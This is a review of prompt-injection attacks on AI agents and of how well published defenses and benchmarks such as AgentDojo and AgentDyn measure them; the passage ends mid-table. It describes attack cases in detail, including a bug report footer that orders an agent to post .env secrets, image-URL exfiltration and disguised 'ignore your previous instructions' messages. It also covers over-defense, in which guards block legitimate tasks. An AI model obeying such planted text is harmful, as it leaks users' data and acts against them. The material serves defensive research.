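# AI agent security defenses: from research prototype to production use

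## Prompt injection, the main kinds of defense, and the steps from paper to product

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a code shell. Prompt injection, named in 2022, is an attack that gets the model to treat planted text as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the form that matters most for agents, in which an attacker with no access to the system leaves instructions in a web page, email or file that the model is likely to read while working for someone else.

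*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 defense papers that had appeared by October 2025, and more have come out since. One recent system, *Kairos* (2026), cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% of cases on a public benchmark. But in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 56 attack scenarios, a substantial fraction of the 41,824 attack runs against 19 models succeeded, and greater capability alone did not make a model more robust. A good laboratory result also doesn't establish whether any product uses the defense or how well it works there.

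### How an agent works, and how a document can redirect it

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which agents run. The user makes a request, and the application passes it to the model together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of the available tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. The model cannot execute anything itself, so the application decides whether to make the call. If it does, it appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. OpenAI says a single turn of its coding agent Codex could involve hundreds of tool calls. By then, most of the text in the conversation may have come from tools and very little from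 the user.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a case in which a software team uses an agent to sort incoming bug reports. The agent can read a report, read and write files in the team's code repository, and post public comments. A stranger files a report about a failed build on macOS, with a plausible error message. Below the message is a paragraph made to look like a system notice. It states that the user is a maintainer who has authorized access to the repository's secrets, and it tells the agent to open a file named .env (where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys), post its contents as a reply, and not mention the instruction.

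The team has asked only for routine sorting. The agent calls the tool that reads the report, and the application adds the full text, including the footer, to the model's input. If the model mistakes the footer for a genuine instruction, it next requests to read .env. The application makes that call too and adds the file's contents to the input. The model then requests to post a comment containing the team's secrets, which puts them on a public page. The team had given the agent permission to make every one of these calls. Microsoft acknowledges that modern models are good at resisting such obvious overrides, but a single failure is enough to expose the secrets.

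Prompt injection works because a language model processes the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results as one sequence, even when developers put separators between them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), a blog post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterized queries fix SQL injection by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) from the text so far, with no built-in distinction between data and instructions, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

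OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Outside researchers reported one example in 2025, an email about "restructuring materials" that asked for an employee's name and address to be sent to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing.

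### Who attacks, and to what end

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to make the system drop its rules. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in indirect prompt injection: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the source's content, and the victim is the user, whose permissions the agent holds. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) notes that the planted text may be invisible to a human reader, such as white letters on a white background, and that a plain text file works as well as any complex format. Research on agent defenses mostly concerns indirect injection.

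Attackers usually want to steal data or make the agent take actions the user never wanted. In data theft, which the security literature calls exfiltration, the agent finds private information and sends it out. Microsoft describes an attack in which the model's answer includes an image whose web address points to the attacker's server and has the user's data encoded in it. The user's browser fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker without a click. Unwanted actions use the user's authority, and include sending phishing links to colleagues or running commands on the user's machine. CyberScoop reported a hypothetical case from OpenAI in which a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email during the task and sends a resignation message instead.

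*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between "sensitive data disclosure" and "rogue actions". The two overlap, since the leak in the bug-report case was made through an unwanted comment, but they require different controls. A check for secrets in outgoing messages might have caught the contents of .env, but it would not have stopped the resignation message, which contains no secret.

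### The families of defense

*Marking untrusted text.* The developer changes the prompt to set outside content apart and tells the model not to obey instructions in it. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, has three modes. It can put random delimiters before and after the content, insert a special character between all its words, or encode it in a form such as base64, which the model can decode but which looks nothing like the user's request. Marking takes little effort and leaves the model unchanged, but its effect depends on how well the model follows the developer's warning.

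*Detectors.* A separate model labels incoming text as an injection or as harmless. If it flags an injection, the application blocks the text, removes the suspicious part or warns the agent. Some detectors use the agent model's internal activations instead of the text. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) belongs to this line of research. OpenAI is skeptical of input filters as a main defense. It reports that fully developed attacks usually get past them because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

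*Training the model.* Developers can also train the agent's own model to ignore instructions that arrive in data. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes two well-known academic methods. StruQ fine-tunes a model on examples where delimiters separate instructions from data, and SecAlign trains it on preferences between alternative responses. Anthropic trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when they recognize and refuse injections in simulated web pages.

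*System-level defenses* sit outside the model and limit which actions the agent may take, regardless of the model's output. They include narrow permissions, fixed rules about tool calls, user confirmation, and information-flow control. In information-flow control, software labels data by trust and secrecy, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before each action. The bug-report agent could still have opened .env under this control, but the application would then have refused to post a public comment because the conversation contained private data.

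The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts defenses slightly differently, into 18 that work on text (marking and most detectors), seven that work inside the model, and 16 that constrain execution.

### Probabilistic and deterministic defenses

Microsoft divides defenses into probabilistic and deterministic ones. Probabilistic defenses, which include marking, detectors and training, lower the likelihood of an attack but may miss some instances. A deterministic defense guarantees by design that a particular attack will fail, even though the system still contains a language model. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses where they are available, but concedes that they often are not. For example, nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically.

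After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a data leak through image addresses, Microsoft blocked that route completely and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Data cannot leave by a route the software has closed, however persuasive the planted text is. But it may still leave by routes that remain open, and the planted text can still mislead the model.

System-level defenses are not always deterministic. In Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, a classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks mismatches. The classifier is separate from the agent's model, but it is also a model and can err. User confirmation is only partly deterministic, since software can guarantee that the question appears but not that anybody reads it. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* adds that constant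 approvals make users less vigilant and take away the autonomy that makes agents useful.

Díaz and colleagues argue that conventional software restrictions don't account for context and can block too much legitimate work, while relying on the model's judgment alone offers no robust guarantee. Google therefore combines the two, as does Microsoft.

### What the measurements mean

Three terms recur in the evidence. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of injection cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Clean utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when no attack is present. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind many of the published figures, calls this benign utility. Over-defense means blocking or deleting harmless content or actions that the user's task needs, and it usually lowers clean utility.

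*CT0* (2026) reports a small test with 32 AgentDojo tasks and two fixed attacks on each, for a total of 64 attacked runs. Without a guard, the attacker succeeded in 16 of those runs (an ASR of 25%), and the agent finished 23 of the 32 tasks when nobody attacked it (a clean utility of 72%). A guard called S1 reduced successful attacks to 4 (6%), but the agent then finished only 13 tasks without an attack (41%). With another guard, S2, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent finished 22 tasks. The difference between 4 and 2 successful attacks in 64 runs is too small to rank the guards on security, but the difference between 13 and 22 finished tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

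*Kairos* combines both quantities into one score by multiplying clean utility by one minus the ASR. For the *CT0* figures, the score is 0.54 with no guard, 0.38 with S1 and 0.67 with S2, so by this measure S1 is worse than no guard at all. A bank might still prefer S1 to no guard, because it may care more about preventing stolen payments than about completing every task. The formula sets a fixed tradeoff between the two, which ought to depend on what the agent is for.

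Over-defense takes other forms too. *The Autonomy Tax* reports a false-positive rate of 70.5% for StruQ, which it attributes to the model reacting to keywords. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an agent defended by Progent, which restricts tool calls by policy, took about 79% as long as the undefended agent, but only because of early refusals, and it completed fewer than 30% of its tasks.

An ASR also depends on which attacks were used and how they were counted. The attacks in *CT0* are static, meaning they were written beforehand and not revised against the guard. An adaptive attacker keeps revising until something works or the budget runs out, which can produce a very different ASR for the same defense. AgentDojo divides successful attacks by all injection cases, whereas Anthropic's browser tests divide them by the attacks that the model actually encountered, because an agent sometimes never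 opens the poisoned page. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable. Low rates can also reflect incompetence, since Debenedetti and colleagues found that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's task after the injection had succeeded.

### From paper to product

Claims that a defense is "in use" cover very different situations. The scale below separates them by the evidence each one requires.

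| Step | What proves it |
|---|---|
| Paper only | The paper itself, where a search finds no public code |
| Code released | A public repository that contains the defense |
| Packaged component | A package listing or vendor documentation showing that outside developers can install or call it |
| Optional or experimental feature | Release notes or documentation that name the product and the setting that turns the defense on |
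| In use in a named product | A statement from the product's maker that the defense runs in that product |
| In use with published measurements | The same statement, plus attack or error rates for the product's agent with the defense running |

Many defenses stop at an early step between paper and product. Of the 41 in the survey by Wang and colleagues, a little over half have public code. Prompt Shields, a packaged detector that Microsoft sells through a programming interface in its Azure cloud service, is further along. Its documentation shows that customers can call the detector, but not whether any do. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes information-flow control based on the work of Costa and colleagues, but Microsoft marks it as experimental and developers must switch it on. The company's command-line coding agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, also keeps its version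 behind a feature flag.

A defense counts as used in a named product only if the source links it to that product. OpenAI does this for Safe Url, a check in ChatGPT that detects when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party and either asks the user or blocks the transfer. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the check works. Microsoft describes Spotlighting as one of several techniques "that we use internally", which doesn't meet this standard because it names no product.

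Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* meets the requirements of the top step. It names the product, describes the model training, the detectors that check tool results and the classifier that checks actions, and gives attack success rates with and without the added safeguards. For Claude Opus 5, for example, attacks that reached the model succeeded 3.8% of the time without the added safeguards and never with them. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, against attacks it selected.

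The scale records only adoption, so a weak filter in a popular product ranks above a strong design that exists only in a repository. Citations do not raise a defense's rank. A method that is used as a comparison in dozens of later papers, but that no public record places in a product, has citation-only uptake.

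## How AgentDojo scores a defense, and why its scores saturated

Many of the near-zero attack rates in defense papers come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in June 2024. AgentDojo runs an agent in simulated applications, plants an attack in their data, and uses software to check what the agent did. Several defenses now have attack rates at or near zero on it, and so do some models with no defense. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that most entrants are so close to the best possible score that it no longer separates them.

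### How one test case runs

AgentDojo has four task suites. Each contains simulated data, such as an inbox or a list of bank transactions, and tools for reading and changing it. Each suite also has user tasks, which are ordinary requests, and injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants done. Each combination of a user task and an injection task from the same suite is one security case.

| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
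|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages, files) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking (transfers, statements) | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a text file, and the attacker wants it to transfer money to another account. Every user task comes with a reference solution, which lists the tool calls that complete it. AgentDojo uses this list to find data the agent will have to read (here, the bill) and puts the attacker's text into a slot in that data. The agent then attempts the task.

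One short program compares the bank's records before and after the run to check whether the agent paid the bill, and another looks for the attacker's transfer. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed checks over a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

The security check can miss partial successes. *Render Before Reading* (2026) evaluates a defense on 130 of these pairs and reports two scores. The strict score counts an attack only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right arguments, while the relaxed score also counts attempts with wrong or missing arguments. If an agent obeys the injection but gets the account number wrong, the strict score counts the attack as failed, even though the defense did nothing to stop it.

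The main built-in attack, "important instructions", is a short message written as if it came from the user. It addresses the model by name, asks it to do the attacker's task before the original one, and ends with the user's name. In the 2024 tests, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of the 629 cases. Three other wordings, including "ignore your previous instructions", succeeded in only 3.7% to 5.7%. A version of "important instructions" that addressed GPT-4o as Claude succeeded about half as often as one that named no model.

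### From extensible framework to fixed test

Debenedetti and colleagues intended AgentDojo to change over time, and they planned to add harder tasks as models improved. They warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops a given attack without being robust, and they designed the software so that researchers can add an attack by writing one function that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text for each slot. They also tested a simple form of adaptation by counting an attack as successful if any of four wordings worked, which raised the success rate against GPT-4o by about ten percentage points.

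Most defense papers test against the handwritten attacks that come with a benchmark and report a single overall ASR, according to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that rewrites its attacks against each defense. For example, *CommandSans* (2025), which removes instructions from tool results, gives its detailed AgentDojo results under the built-in important-instructions attack.

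Much of this is probably because the benchmark is cheap to run and its results are easy to compare. In 2024 a full run of the 629 cases on GPT-4o cost about $35, and the result could be compared directly with those in earlier papers. An adaptive attack takes new work for every defense, and Ma and colleagues point out that the strongest ones often involved people, which makes them hard to repeat. There has also been less research on attacks than on defenses. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) surveyed recent papers from leading AI and security venues and found that 79% of the effort went into defenses.

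### When the undefended agent already resists

Ma and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defense on the 389 cases in the Banking, Slack and Travel suites. The static attack succeeded in only one case, or 0.3%. Any defense added to this agent therefore starts with a near-perfect score, and a filter that did nothing would look as secure as the best published design.

*GRAD* (2026) found nearly the same with another model, DeepSeek Flash. One of 70 attack runs against an undefended agent succeeded (1.43%). The paper also verified that the attack text had reached the agent in every run.

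One explanation is that newer models were trained on this attack. Li and colleagues think that many of them, including the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, were probably trained on widely used attack templates like it. If so, a model may have learned to recognize this message without becoming better at ignoring other instructions in data, and a test that uses only this message cannot detect the difference.

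Researchers can avoid the problem by testing on older models. Li and colleagues concentrate on models such as GPT-4o because attacks still succeed against them, so a defense can make a measurable difference. But few developers would build an agent on these models today, and a filter that helps GPT-4o may only add cost and block legitimate work on a newer model.

### What zero successes in 629 cases would establish

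Suppose a defended agent goes through all 629 cases and the attacker never succeeds. If the cases were independent draws from one population of attacks, each with probability *p* of success, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^629. That chance drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.48%, so zero successes would rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.48%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could still expect almost five successes.

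But the cases are far from independent. They combine 97 user tasks with only 27 attacker goals, and the static attack puts each goal into the same message. An agent that recognizes the message will probably pass nearly all the cases. *GRAD* similarly notes that, in its own runs, several attack configurations on one user task do not count as independent tasks.

The bound depends heavily on what counts as an independent case. Zero successes would rule out only success rates above about 3% if the 97 user tasks are the independent units, and only rates above about 10% if the 27 attacker goals are. These figures are illustrations, because nobody knows how strongly the cases depend on each other. Only one wording of the attack was tested, so the results give no useful bound for other wordings. Published margins of error have the same problem. The 2024 paper gives GPT-4o's 47.7% a margin of 3.9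 points, which assumes 629 independent cases and is little help in predicting how the agent would respond to a different message.

Adding more cases of the same kind would not fix this, because the benchmark's designers wrote the goals and chose the message instead of drawing the cases from real attacks. Real attackers also look for a text that works rather than picking one at random.

Zero successes would show only that this agent, with this model and this defense, never fully achieved any of the 27 goals after reading that message in these simulated applications. How much of that is due to the defense depends on how often the attack succeeds without it. Against undefended GPT-4o, the attack succeeds in 47.7% of cases, or 300 of 629, so a fall to zero is strong evidence that the defense stops the message. At Claude Haiku 4.5's rate, the attack would succeed in about two of the 629 cases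 without the defense, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance.

An agent that completes no tasks also has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Ma and colleagues left out the Workspace suite because its documents were too long for the agents they tested. In a preliminary run, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of Workspace cases, all of which count as failed attacks in the ASR.

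### How simple filters reached the top

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, asked how simple a defense could be and still do well on the existing benchmarks. They put two filters, which they call firewalls, between the agent and its tools. Each filter is a language model with a short prompt. The Minimizer removes any information the user's task does not require from outgoing tool calls. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool result to leave out anything that looks like an injection. The team used the same Sanitizer prompt for every model and benchmark.

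They tested the filters on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has 400 security cases in which the agent chooses tools for a task in two stages. InjecAgent gives the agent prepared tool results and does not measure utility. τ-bench consists of realistic conversations, to which the team added data-stealing attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the Sanitizer alone produced these results:

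| Benchmark | ASR, no defense | ASR, Sanitizer | Clean utility, no defense | Clean utility, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 67.5% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |
| InjecAgent (basic attack) | 8.3% | 0.3% | not measured | not measured |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The paper claims perfect security on all four benchmarks, but its own ASB figure contradicts this. The team attributes the remaining successful attacks on ASB to harmless attacker tools, which the Sanitizer doesn't block but ASB still counts. The loss of clean utility on AgentDojo is also uncertain, because the main results show a loss of 9 points, while the appendix gives the Sanitizer 67.7%, a loss of 15 points.

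A short prompt matched the best security scores of much more complicated designs, so those scores cannot show whether a complicated design is worth building. Attack success rate (ASR) alone is even less informative. On τ-bench, an ordinary injection detector also reached an ASR of 0%, but the agent completed only 6.9% of its tasks with the detector in place.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested the Sanitizer's zero ASR by attacking it on the Slack suite in three stages, moving to the next only when the previous one failed. The standard attack never succeeded. They then tried seven templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy metadata, and finally had a language model rewrite the attack over ten rounds using feedback from the defense. The total ASR across the three stages was 30.0%.

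### Scoring errors in AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that some AgentDojo injections overwrote information that the agent needed. In the bill-payment case, the attacker's text replaced the items and the amount due, so no agent could have paid the bill, even one that resisted the attack. In the revised version, the bill keeps its contents (a car rental for 98.70) and the injection comes after them.

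They also object to strict utility checks. In one Slack task, the agent must summarize an article and send the summary to Alice. The original check requires Alice's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the summary and also the attacker's link fails the user's task. The revised check tests for the right content instead. The old rule may not have been a mistake, since Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as completing the task "without any adversarial side effects", and the revision partly changes what the utility score measures.

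For undefended GPT-4o, the two changes raised utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% but left the ASR almost unchanged, at 34.2% before and 34.3% after. (In these tests, the team used a variant of the standard message that also tells the agent which tool to call.) The Sanitizer had appeared to raise utility under attack from 60.9% to 68.0% on the original benchmark, but on the revised one the agent scored 72.2% without it and 72.6% with it, so the apparent gain came largely from the scoring.

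The way papers average the suites can matter more than these repairs. The audit used a later AgentDojo release with 949 security cases, 560 of them in Workspace, where attacks seldom succeed. Its overall attack success rate of 34.2% is the unweighted average of the four suite rates. Pooling all 949 cases would give about 23% for the same runs. The overall figures in *CommandSans* match the pooled method. It reports 4.95% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a naive baseline defense, although the rate in the Slack suite alone was 25.7%. Overall rates from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

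ASB's main error affects the attack rate itself. ASB has the agent choose tools for each stage of a task, then adds the attacker's tool to the selection even if the agent did not choose it. If the agent calls that tool, ASB records a successful attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed the forced addition and let the agent choose from the full set, which still included the attacker's tools. GPT-4o's ASR fell from 67.5% to 9.25%. They conclude that most of the original attack success came from the benchmark, which holds for GPT-4o but not for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, whose ASR fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%.

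ASB's utility score is also flawed. The benchmark's tools return the same answers whatever the agent asks, and the score depends only on whether the agent called the expected tools, in any order. Llama 3.3 70B reached 100% clean utility by calling every available tool at every step. The team recommends that researchers stop using ASB and InjecAgent for security evaluations and use the revised AgentDojo with stronger attacks.

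### AgentDyn and instructions worth following

AgentDojo's data rarely contains an instruction from a third party that the agent ought to follow, so a defense can ignore or delete every instruction it finds there with little effect on its score. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defense can also do well by locking the plan at the start.

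AgentDyn removes both shortcuts. It has 60 open-ended user tasks in three suites (shopping, GitHub and daily life) and 28 attacker goals, which combine into 560 injection cases. Every task requires the agent to plan as it goes and includes at least one helpful instruction that it must follow to finish. For example, a bank may respond to a payment over $500 with a notice that the user must verify the account with a one-time code sent by email. The user never mentioned email, but the agent has to open the inbox and find the code. A detector may delete the notice because it reads like an instruction, and a plan made in advance may leave out the email tool.

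The tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps against 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve about three applications instead of one or two. Attackers can write only where outsiders plausibly could. On a web page, the injection goes into an advertising banner, whereas AgentDojo may put it in the main text of a harmless user's site.

Li and colleagues tested ten defenses with the important-instructions attack. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a trained model based on Llama 3.3 70B. Utility under attack is the share of user tasks the agent completes when an injection is present.

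| Defense | Method | Clean utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | Detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
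| Meta SecAlign 70B | Model training | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the allowed tools before reading any data | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a program and controls its data flows | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls by a policy that it updates | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

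Six of the ten defenses kept the ASR below 5%, but all six completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent. DRIFT completed the most of the six, at 30.0%, compared with 53.3% for the undefended agent. With only 60 tasks, small differences in clean utility could be due to chance, such as prompt sandwiching's ten-point gain, which is six tasks. Chance cannot explain a fall from 32 completed tasks to none.

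The losses have different causes. ProtectAI and PIGuard could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard2 did no visible damage until an attack appeared, when it discarded the entire tool result, including the information the agent needed. Tool Filter blocked tools that had seemed unnecessary at the start, and Progent's mistakes about permissions accumulated over long tasks until almost no useful tool remained. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed no tasks because the program it writes at the start could not handle steps that emerged later. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own tests on AgentDyn because, they say, it needs extensive policies written for each suite.

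Meta SecAlign did best overall, although its attack success rate (9.0%) looks modestly lower than the original Llama model's (11.9%). The original completed only 10% of the user tasks, compared with 55% for Meta SecAlign, so it may have been too weak to carry out many of the attacks.

AgentDyn tests over-defense much better than it tests security. Its standard attack is as static as AgentDojo's. Without a defense, that attack succeeded in 0.87% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.37% against GPT-5-mini. Li and colleagues designed other attacks around the benchmark's scenarios, but these succeeded in only 3.0% and 2.1% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the attacks are weak against the latest models and say their main interest is utility.

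The utility results have limits too. Every AgentDyn task contains a helpful instruction and requires replanning, while almost none in AgentDojo require replanning. Real products probably fall somewhere between, and a company whose agent only files invoices might lose little by fixing the plan in advance. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because they often stopped to ask otherwise. This makes tasks easier to score but removes a safeguard that many products use. The low scores are unlikely to reflect hostility toward the defenses, since three of AgentDyn's authors also helped create PIGuard and DRIFT.

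### Uses that remain for a fixed suite

Fixed test suites are still useful for regression testing, in which developers rerun the same tests after each change to check whether it broke something that used to work. A new model, an edited system prompt or an extra tool can reopen an old weakness. If an agent passed every AgentDojo case last month and fails 20 today, the developer knows it has regressed on those cases, even if the earlier perfect score proved little about new attacks. The failed cases also show which tool call to investigate.

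The tasks without attacks may be even more valuable here, because a sudden drop in completed tasks is an early sign of over-defense. Running AgentDojo's 97 user tasks on GPT-4o cost about $4 in 2024. AgentDyn can provide the same check for agents that have to follow instructions they find while working. *GRAD* offers a practical model for such a test. It runs each of 35 fixed user tasks once without an attack and twice with one, and separately records whether the task was completed, whether the attack succeeded and whether the attack text arrived.

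A fixed suite also lets researchers compare many systems under the same conditions. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four suites, with identical scoring, to study whether security comparisons between models still hold when the attack arrives by a different route. A known attack is still a quick first test for a new defense. If the defense fails against a message that has been public since 2024, its developers can fix that before they start adaptive testing.

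## Reproducing published results and maintaining the code

Other researchers can check a published attack rate in three ways. A rerun uses the released code with the original model and tasks to test whether it gives the reported number. A reimplementation rebuilds the benchmark or defense from its description, which can expose choices missing from the paper. A transfer test applies the defense to another model, attack or set of tasks. These checks can give different results. For example, a filter may match its published score exactly in a rerun but fail on a model that its developers never tried.

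### AgentDojo in a second implementation

Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests on a UK government site, contains a separate implementation of the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues. It uses AgentDojo's tasks but runs the agent and its tool calls through different software, and it leaves out the defenses. In June 2025 its developers ran two undefended models against the important-instructions attack and compared the results with the original leaderboard:

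| Model | Measure | Original | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 snapshot) | Clean utility | 69.1% | 68.8% ± 4.8 |
| | Utility under attack | 50.1% | 49.4% ± 1.6 |
| | ASR | 47.7% | 31.4% ± 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Clean utility | 88.7% | 83.3% ± 3.8 |
| | Utility under attack | 77.3% | 71.9% ± 1.5 |
| | ASR | 7.3% | 8.5% ± 0.9 |

GPT-4o completed about as many user tasks as in the original June 2024 run, but its attack success rate was 16 points lower, on the same snapshot of the model. A change in the tasks is a likely cause. The original run had 629 cases. Inspect Evals uses version 1.2.1 of the tasks, which adds 320 cases by raising the number of attacker goals in the Workspace suite from six to 14. If none of the added attacks worked and nothing else changed, the 300 original successes out of 949 cases would give a rate of 31.6%. That is almost exactly the new figure,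 although the different agent software and repairs to the tasks may also have contributed.

At least some of the new goals came from *agentdojo inspect*, a US government copy of the benchmark. Its developers fixed bugs, removed weak tasks and added Workspace attacks that steal data in bulk. The main version of AgentDojo later included those attacks and most of the fixes. If a paper reports "47.7% on AgentDojo" without a version number, readers therefore can't tell which version of the test was used.

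### The repeat study of Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting an agent to the actions its task needs. A language model writes the permissions from the user's request and can update them as the agent works, and ordinary software enforces them. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran the public Progent code with a much weaker agent. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights, hosted on a single Nvidia H200 chip. The same model also wrote the permissions, for which Shi and colleagues had used GPT-4o. Because they replaced both models, their experiment tests whether Progent's results transfer to other models, although they call it a reproduction and extension.

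The team took the first eight user tasks in each of the Banking, Slack and Workspace suites and paired each task with every attacker goal in its suite, which gave 160 cases. They dropped the Travel suite because the small model got stuck in very long loops there. Each case ran without a defense, then with Progent against AgentDojo's standard attack, and then with Progent against an adaptive attack written for this defense. The adaptive attack presents the malicious action as a harmless, already authorized step so that the model that updates the permissions might allow it. The team ran the study three times at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and the table gives the averages.

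| Suite | ASR, no defense | ASR, Progent, standard attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defense | Utility under attack, Progent, standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

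In the reproduction, Progent cut attack success to about a sixth of its undefended level, compared with about a fortieth in the original paper, so the study supports the direction of the published result but not its size. With Progent, the agent also completed fewer than half as many Slack tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Some attacks may have failed simply because the agent got less done.

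The study offers much weaker evidence about adaptive attackers. The percentages correspond to 17 successes in 480 runs for the standard attack and 13 for the adaptive one, and a difference of four is too small to show that the adaptive version was weaker. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. They acknowledge that the low number may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. They did not test attacks optimized using the model's weights, or attacks that use only tools the agent is already allowed to call.

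No Workspace attack succeeded, even without Progent, so the team examined a run to check whether the injections were reaching the model. The model read the planted text in a calendar entry but still answered the user's question. It could carry out three of the six Workspace goals when asked directly. Because attacks failed without the defense, this suite cannot show whether Progent works, and its zeros lower every average. For Banking and Slack alone, mean attack success fell from 38.7% to 6.3% with Progent.

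The averages varied little between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for Progent under the standard attack, so the setup behaves consistently on these 160 cases. All three runs used the same tasks, so they don't measure how Progent would do on others.

An outsider could rebuild much of the study because AgentDojo, the Qwen model and Progent are all publicly available. The paper names the scripts for the single and repeated runs and says that the raw logs "are retained", but its reproducibility section links to neither. All four authors work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so the company has an interest in a good result. They still report the lost utility and the extra model calls prominently.

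### Moving defenses to other models, attacks and inputs

Narisetty and colleagues kept AgentDojo's standard attack and changed the model. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, changed both the attack and the model. They used AgentDojo's Banking suite, where an agent typically takes several steps, and combined its 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals with four kinds of injection, for 576 cases. The injections were direct instructions, messages to ignore earlier instructions, injections in the style of the InjecAgent benchmark, and disguised text meant to get past filters. The team tested six simple defenses and published detailed results for three open-weight models.

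| Defense | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 81.9% | 99.7% |
| Warning in the prompt | 99.7% | 86.3% | 99.7% |
| Spotlighting | 98.8% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
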